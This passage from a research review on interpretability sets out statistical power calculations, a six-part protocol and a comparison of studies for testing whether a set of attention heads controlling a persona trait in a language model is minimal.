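*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes a statistical test for minimality. It compares the effect of removing a connection from a circuit with that of removing a randomly added one. If removing the original connection has a significantly smaller effect, the circuit contains an unnecessary part. The test uses a stricter significance level when it checks many connections. It can show that a circuit is not minimal, but a circuit can pass because there was too little data to detect the unnecessary part.

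Detecting a small change in a persona score takes many replies. To show that each of 17 heads is necessary, we could restore one at a time and check whether the trait score rises. If replies typically differ from their mean by one grade out of four, detecting a five-point rise on a 100-point scale with 80% probability takes about 730 replies from each version of the model. Detecting a one-point rise takes about 18,000. Using the same questions for every version would reduce the number of replies needed, but similarity among replies to the same question would increase it.

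### A test protocol

To show convincingly that a set is minimal, researchers should first specify the unit, the edit, the token positions, the trait threshold and the acceptable loss of capability. They could then test the claim in six parts.

1. Run the search several times with different seeds and prompt samples, and test every resulting set on the same new prompts.
2. Leave out each member in turn, and test all smaller subsets if the set is small enough. Then rescore the components outside the set, to find backups.
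3. Compare the set with at least 19 random sets that have the same number of components in each layer. Add sets found for other personas as a second control.
4. Have a judge grade written replies on subjects that the search did not use, without knowing which edit produced them.
5. Measure several traits that the search did not target, along with capability.
6. Make the same kind of edit to the same components in both directions, to test removal and installation.

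The table compares four studies on the last four parts. A dash means that the study reports no such test.

| Set | Random sets | Written replies | Untargeted traits | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering at the Source*, heads in three layers | Yes | Yes | – | Steering only |
| 17-head repair | Multiple choice only | Yes, medical only | – | Removal only |
| Twelve units for sycophancy | – | – | Yes | Removal only |
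| Haseeb and Tahir, five heads | Ten, matched by layer | Yes | – | Installation in activations only |

None of the four studies includes a leave-one-out check or repeats the search on the same model with new seeds. Haseeb and Tahir come closest to a repeated search, because any two of their fine-tuned models shared seven of their ten highest-ranked heads. Kim and Choi's 128 components work in both directions, but on an internal signal rather than a judged persona. Each of Vetter and colleagues' sets is a single latent, so no smaller set of latents is possible, but a latent that worked in one direction often failed in the other.

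Haseeb and Tahir's set would be the easiest to check for minimality. Its five heads have 30 smaller non-empty subsets, so testing them all with 144 answers each would take 4,320 answers per fine-tuned model. Nine prompts would be too few to detect small differences, but the experiment could easily use more. If every smaller subset fell short of the chosen threshold, the five heads would be a minimal set for those questions. Proving that they are also a minimum set would require ruling out about 4.6 billion other sets of four or fewer heads in the model.
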